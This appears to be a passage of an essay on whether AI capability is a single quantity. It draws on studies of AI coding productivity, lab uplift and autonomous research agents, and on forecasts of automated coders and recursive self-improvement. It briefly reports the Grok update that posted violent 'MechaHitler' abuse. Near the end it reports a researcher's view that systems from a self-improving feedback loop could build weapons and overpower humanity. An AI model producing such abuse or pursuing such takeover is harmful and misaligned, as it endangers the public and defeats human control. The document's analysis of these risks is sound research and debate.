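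The developers gained experience while the models were improving, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. He and colleagues tried to measure the effects of three model releases and, as a check, tested a fake release date in August 2025. The fake release seemed to help as much as the real ones, though August wasn't an ideal choice because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that month. The company's records are consistent both with better models producing the gain, which would support the quantity view, and with people having to learn to work with the models, which would support the situated view.

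### From writing code to releasing software

Programmers can write much more code without releasing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a programmer's code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% once they had agents that work alone. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

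More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but MIT Sloan notes that downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. This is weak evidence about the quality of the new apps, because people have limited time to spend on their phones.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for human effort. A standard formula with this elasticity is

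output = (½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

A is AI effort and H is human effort. Both start at 1, with equal weights assumed for simplicity. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even infinite AI effort would raise output by only 26%. If A and H both rise to 2.8, output also rises to 2.8.

The ceiling comes from the steps that people still do, so it moves when AI takes over one of them. This happened with code review at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company responded by automating much of the work. The share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also approved more changes without commenting.

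The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but this doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company's count of pull requests would have missed such damage, and it left out the cost. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Organisations can also restrict the use of AI tools. A member of Google's Chrome team who took part in METR's first trial writes on domenic.me that company policy barred him from using most cutting-edge AI coding tools at work. Before the trial, he had practised with AI only on weekend side projects. Company rules can therefore leave programmers with little experience of AI, which makes it harder to separate the two explanations. Inexperience probably wasn't the main problem in that trial, though, since AI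 slowed programmers by a similar amount whether or not they had previously used Cursor, the main tool.

### What nobody told the model

He and colleagues also compared new and old code within one company. In collections of code created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older collections, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two was statistically significant. A slow organisation probably explains little of this difference, because both kinds of code belonged to the same company, with the same target and AI tools.

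Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, so the models may have lacked context. Or they may have been less skilled at Ruby, which the company's old core uses, than at the TypeScript, Python and Go in its newer services. Giving the models a thorough written history of the old code would help to distinguish between these explanations. If they still did badly, missing context would be a less likely explanation.

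METR's first trial gives more direct evidence of missing context. The projects had over a million lines of code on average, and the programmers had worked on them for about five years. AI slowed the programmers down more on jobs they knew well, and they reported that it didn't use the unwritten knowledge that insiders rely on. But they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code, so the AI's lack of skill probably contributed too. The trial had 16 programmers, which was too few to measure each factor separately.

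General programming experience is different from knowing one project well. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research that found AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, with all of the gain among experienced programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI for more of their code (37% compared with 27%) but hardly benefited. One likely reason is that experienced programmers can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

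Novices in a biology laboratory may have had the same difficulty. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best language models of mid-2025. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

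The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial benefit. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and in a post hoc analysis, models raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models helped, if anything, but much less than their test scores might have suggested.

All three explanations could apply to a real laboratory, but slow organisation wasn't a major obstacle in this one, which was fully equipped and let the novices make as many attempts as they liked. Part of the trouble was the models' lack of skill, because they often gave incorrect DNA sequences. The models probably also lacked context. They had only the information about the experiment that the novices typed or photographed, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model,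 perhaps because a video can show how an experienced person handles the equipment. The researchers also suggest that novices may not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong.

### Agents with time and money to spare

A test that isolates missing skill would give AI agents everything they need and then leave them alone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. The researchers took the research questions from two AI papers that weren't yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

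The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. Both papers ran to ten pages, one over the limit.

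Missing skill is the best explanation for this, because the agents had much of the information they needed and didn't use it well. They could get reviews from other AI systems, which pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts found, but they mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Missing context explains some of it, because the original researchers had spent months learning what would count as a good answer. Organisational delays can't explain it, since the agents needed nobody's approval and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

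Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's model. Newer models may do better.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, shows how well AI can do in a favourable setting. Porting a program means rewriting it to do the same job in a different language or on a different system. AI agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

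Bun already had tests, so the agents could quickly find out whether new code worked. The new version had to behave like the old one, so anyone unsure what it should do in an odd case could run the old program to check. An engineer supervised the work and could settle questions the tests didn't cover.

This is strong evidence that skill measured on programming tests can carry over to a large real project. But the project resembled both those tests and the environments in which developers train models to program. Bun's developers had spent years producing the old code and its test suite, which gave the agents much of the context they needed. A company with the same amount of code but no test suite couldn't expect the same speed from the same model.

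Agents have also done well in AI research when a computer could score the results. Kirgis and colleagues list tasks on which agents beat human experts, such as speeding up the training of a small language model and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers did similar engineering, but no program could determine whether a research question was worth pursuing or when they had answered it.

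Employers therefore need to know which parts of a job a system will fail at, and an overall score doesn't show this. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare such a score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of her jumps, which is less useful than knowing that she can clear two metres. They estimated 18 abilities, such as kinds of memory and reasoning, for six AI systems and asked 410 employees which of these abilities mattered most in their work.

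A system gets a high suitability score if it is strong in the abilities that matter most for a job. But the score doesn't show whether the system is good enough to do the job, so an employer still has to try it out. The 18 abilities also describe only the worker, not whether the workplace has good tests or written records, which seem to have made a large difference to the programmers.

### AI as normal technology

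The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people often confuse what a model can do with the effect it will have on the world. Narayanan describes four stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay of the same name. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters find uses for the products, such as making simple apps for themselves. Then people and institutions change how they work. Benchmarks measure progress in the first stage, and the later stages can move much more slowly.

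Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor brought little benefit. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades.

On their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says that tools that write research reports are more useful than web agents that shop for people, which have to take costly actions. Returning a wrong purchase is more trouble than skipping a bad paragraph in a report. For this reason, he wants to measure reliability separately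 from capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is compatible with most of the quantity view. Capability could be a single amount that rises predictably with compute even if adoption determines how fast it changes the economy. They mainly deny that a gain in capability brings a proportionate gain in useful work.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that advanced AI won't be slow to spread, and that AI able to improve itself would make the supposed obstacles irrelevant. The comparison with electricity is weakest here, because a sufficiently capable AI system might redesign the factory around itself, which a motor couldn't do.

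The AI Futures Project cites Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, as evidence that people don't wait for AI to be safe before using it. After an untested update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. This shows that a serious public failure needn't stop people from using AI. But users risk little by asking Grok a question, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about tasks where errors have serious consequences, such as medical decisions.

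Better models can remove some of these obstacles more easily than others. A better model supplies missing skill by definition. It can also find missing context by reading old messages or asking the right colleague, though some of it was never recorded, and the colleague may not want to help. Organisations can change faster than the history of electricity suggests, since the company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its code review to AI within months. But that company was unusually keen on AI and didn't need outside approval, whereas a hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients.

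The argument from self-improvement depends on AI becoming able to do AI research, including the open-ended parts. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that agents could not yet do this in mid-2026. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote the study, so its fit with their view is unsurprising, but they published the expert reviews so that others can check their conclusions.

The company could test the disagreement on its older code. It could give the next few models the same code, with no new documentation or tests, and see whether the 12% gain rises towards the 44% in newer code. If it does, the models are overcoming the obstacle themselves, as the critics expect. If the gain rises only after employees write down what they know and build the missing tests, progress on older code will depend on how soon the company can give them time for that work.

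## How the answer changes a forecast

A forecaster has to assume an answer in advance, whereas a company can wait and see whether new models get better at its old code. The most influential forecasts treat capability as a single quantity at some step in the calculation, but not all at the same step, so an objection to one forecast may not apply to another.

### Three routes to the automated coder

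The AI Futures Project tries to predict when the first "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would take.

All three use the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters can convert it into ECI points by assuming that each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points, which is Altman's formula with the ECI as the measure of intelligence.

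The first route is to extend the time-horizon trend until it reaches the length an automated coder would need. Nobody knows this length, and the AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite length would be enough. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, it is about 28 months away. If it needs ten working years, it is about 41 months away. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up as effective compute grows.

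The second route uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In the simplest version of this route, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. If uplift in August 2026 was instead 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

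The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That would imply a doubling time of two months, but the forecasters used a longer one because the newer model was unusually good. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean.

The third route uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so the forecasters extend this trend and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue reflects what customers find useful, which a benchmark may not. But it depends on profit margins and the share of its compute that a company uses to serve customers.

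| Step | Claims it needs |
|---|---|
| Convert effective compute into ECI points | One dimension, units, resources |
| Extend the time horizon | One dimension, units, and carry-over from METR's tasks to a company's own code |
| Extend coding uplift | One dimension within coding, and carry-over from the tasks AI speeds up now to the rest |
| Extend revenue | One dimension, units, and carry-over from what customers buy to what software engineers do |

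Uplift depends least on the quantity view, because people can measure it in hours saved on real work. But extending the uplift trend still assumes that the remaining coding tasks need more of the same ability. Halstead worries that those tasks may need good judgement and reliable alignment with what people want. If these improve more slowly than technical skill and technical skill can't replace them, the trend will slow.

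The three routes gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the routes share a projection of effective compute and the same people chose the other numbers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. It also says that the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

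### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sharply changed the forecast. METR had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's own capability index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

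Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

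"Twice as fast" depends on the units claim, so if recent benchmarks have stretched the scale, some of the acceleration isn't real. The estimate also depends on which models are included, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are added. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

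Someone who rejects the index would lose only part of the case for a short timeline. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolate from the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, which points to late 2027, and from staff reports of their own speed-up, which point to mid-2028. Neither method requires a scale with equal steps of capability. But staff may overestimate their speed-up, and METR treated informal staff polls, with answers as high as 12 times, as very weak evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

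### Whether each gain pays for the next

AI can speed up AI research for a while without starting a process that keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what the second would require. Their baseline model has two steps:

1. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency together determine capability.
2. Capability, human researchers and existing algorithms together determine how fast algorithms improve.

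Better algorithms therefore raise capability, which helps to produce still better algorithms. To find out whether this loop sustains itself, the economists hold compute and the number of researchers fixed and use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate at which algorithms improve. It is usually below 1, because the easiest ideas go first. c is the effect of better algorithms on capability, and b is the effect of capability on the rate of improvement. If a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress slows down. If b rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up. (These values are invented.)

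The first step depends on the one-dimension claim and the resources claim. The second depends on the carry-over claim, at least from what the capability measure tests to AI research. Neither depends on the units claim. If we replaced capability with its square, c would double and b would halve, so b × c would stay the same. A forecaster can therefore ask whether the loop sustains itself without knowing whether one model is twice as capable as another.

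Using the ECI, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI to sustain its own progress, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. To see where such a threshold comes from, take an invented example in which better algorithms add 6 points a year, but only because research effort grows 2.3-fold each year. Each point then takes about 15% more effort than the last, since 1.15 to the sixth power is about 2.3. If each point also makes research 15% more productive, AI can supply that extra effort without more people or chips.

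They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, that makes research 3.6 times as productive, but the threshold requires 8.1 times. They conclude that the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself yet, but that it was getting stronger and might soon do so. METR's later findings fit a strengthening loop but don't show that it has passed the threshold, because Anthropic has kept getting more compute.

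Money can create a second feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips and data, and those produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower, but it can add to the first.

### How many first-year students equal one Alec Radford?

A month later, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticised how the standard growth model treats research. That model is

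dA/dt = δ × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and R is research effort. λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant.

The standard model treats R as a single amount, so one researcher who contributes 1,000 units counts the same as 1,000 researchers who contribute one unit each. It therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same objection applies to replacing a capable AI system with enough copies of a weaker one.

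He therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Multiplying efficiency by the available compute gives X, the amount of AI labour. (Tadepalli calls X "effective compute", but it has nothing to do with training.) Human researchers supply an amount L. Total research effort is then

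R = [α<sup>1/σ</sup> X<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − α)<sup>1/σ</sup> L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

as long as α is no greater than X/(L + X). Above that, people help with the automated tasks too, and R is simply L + X. σ is how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At 0, it can't do so at all. The table gives R when σ is 0.5 and L is 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 1 | AI labour of 9 | AI labour of 99 |
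|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 3.96 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 55 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The standard model would give the results in the bottom row no matter what share of tasks AI could do. In Tadepalli's model, a company whose AI can do half the tasks gains very little by running 99 units of AI labour instead of 9, because its people still do the other half. A company with only one unit gains nothing by automating more tasks, because it has to spread that unit over more of them.

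For progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, both kinds of progress have to be fast enough:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The smaller of these two returns determines the long-run growth rate. If the smaller return is r, each doubling of cumulative research, adjusted for duplication, eventually multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>r−1</sup>.

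Tadepalli's central estimates of r are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. At the efficiency estimate, each doubling of research speeds up growth by only about 5%. If capability were the only constraint, each doubling would make growth more than five times as fast. When he drew the inputs at random from the published ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases, but he warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency alone was fast enough in 56% of cases, so adding the capability condition changed the result only modestly. Most of the uncertainty was about efficiency, which the standard model also has to estimate.

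His model also keeps part of the quantity view. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates the automated share by ranking tasks by how long they take people and assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. He takes the lengths from 96 of METR's tasks and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. This estimate requires both the one-dimension claim and the carry-over claim. The two rejected AI papers suggest that length alone doesn't determine which tasks an agent will fail at. He also leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues list as a possible bottleneck.

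The two papers estimate different things, so their answers, "no" and "49%", conflict less than they appear to. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps to estimate whether the loop sustains itself now. Tadepalli estimates whether it eventually would if past rates continued. Both say better data on algorithmic efficiency would be especially valuable.

### Nine good skills and one bad one

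Suppose a job needs ten skills. An AI system succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them and 20% of the time at the tenth. Its average is 91%. If the job fails whenever any skill fails, and the failures are independent, the system completes the job with probability

0.99<sup>9</sup> × 0.20 = 0.18

or 18%. Making the nine good skills perfect would raise this only to 20%. A system that succeeded 91% of the time at all ten would have the same average but finish about 39% of jobs.

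Now suppose the ten skills are translating from ten languages. A company receives the same number of documents in each and earns the same for every correct translation. The system earns 91% of the possible income, the same as its average accuracy, and it doesn't matter which languages its mistakes are in. If the company can turn down documents in the language the system translates badly, the system gets 99% of the rest right, so the average is too low a forecast.

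A forecast based on an average is therefore safest where strengths can make up for weaknesses. For AI research, σ measures how far they can do so. If AI can do 90% of research tasks, unlimited AI labour could multiply research at most 10-fold when σ is 0, about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, and about 760,000-fold at 0.83, the top of his range.

### What to watch over the next few years

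The three views lead to different predictions about results that outsiders could observe.

| | Quantity view | Pluralist view | Situated and developmental view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model in a field where its developer bought no special data | Improves about as much as elsewhere | Improves little | Improves little until it has worked there |
| A developer buys a lot of simulated accounting practice | Other fields gain too, if the practice raises capability | Accounting gains, and most other fields don't | Helps less than practice on a real company's accounts |
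| Two similar firms use the same model, but one started a year earlier | Similar gains | Similar gains on similar work | Larger gains at the firm that started earlier |

For programming and AI research, the two views mostly predict the same thing. Developers have paid for a great deal of training in these fields, and the models work there every day alongside the people who built them. A rise in general ability would also improve performance there. Even very rapid improvement in coding over the next year would therefore do little to settle which view is right. The same improvement in a field where no developer had paid for training, at a firm with no experience of AI, would be strong evidence for the quantity view.

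Some evidence already counts against extrapolating from test results to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. If real tasks were harder only by a constant factor, AI would be limited to shorter tasks, but task length should double just as fast as it does on tests. The slower growth suggests that something needed for real work isn't improving as quickly as test performance, though four months is a short period.

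Useful gains may also come without a better model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts significant improvements from fairly simple changes to the harness. A forecast based only on training compute would omit these gains, and when they appeared, the forecaster could mistake them for a rise in the model's own ability.

Even if AI progress is uneven, as pluralists expect, it need not be slow or safe. Cunningham and colleagues consider a version of their model with a narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad one, which the rest of the economy needs. Only the narrow one appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating on its own. AI research could therefore speed up dramatically while AI remained poor at nursing or running a business.

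Unevenness could also stop such an acceleration. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each taking half the compute, and AI can improve only one. If that part becomes 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other part still needs as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A spurt could still produce dangerous systems before it ended, especially if AI improved at the skills needed to attack computers or design weapons.

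Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, expects systems produced by a full feedback loop to be able to develop new weapons quickly and overpower humanity. Most people in her field think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, and many outside it dispute the premises. A pluralist who disputes them has to identify a skill that such an attack needs and that AI will continue to lack, even if developers spend money on improving it. If developers raised the weak skill in the ten-skill job from 20% to 90%, the average across skills would rise only from 91% to 98%, but the share of jobs the system finishes would rise from 18% to 82%.
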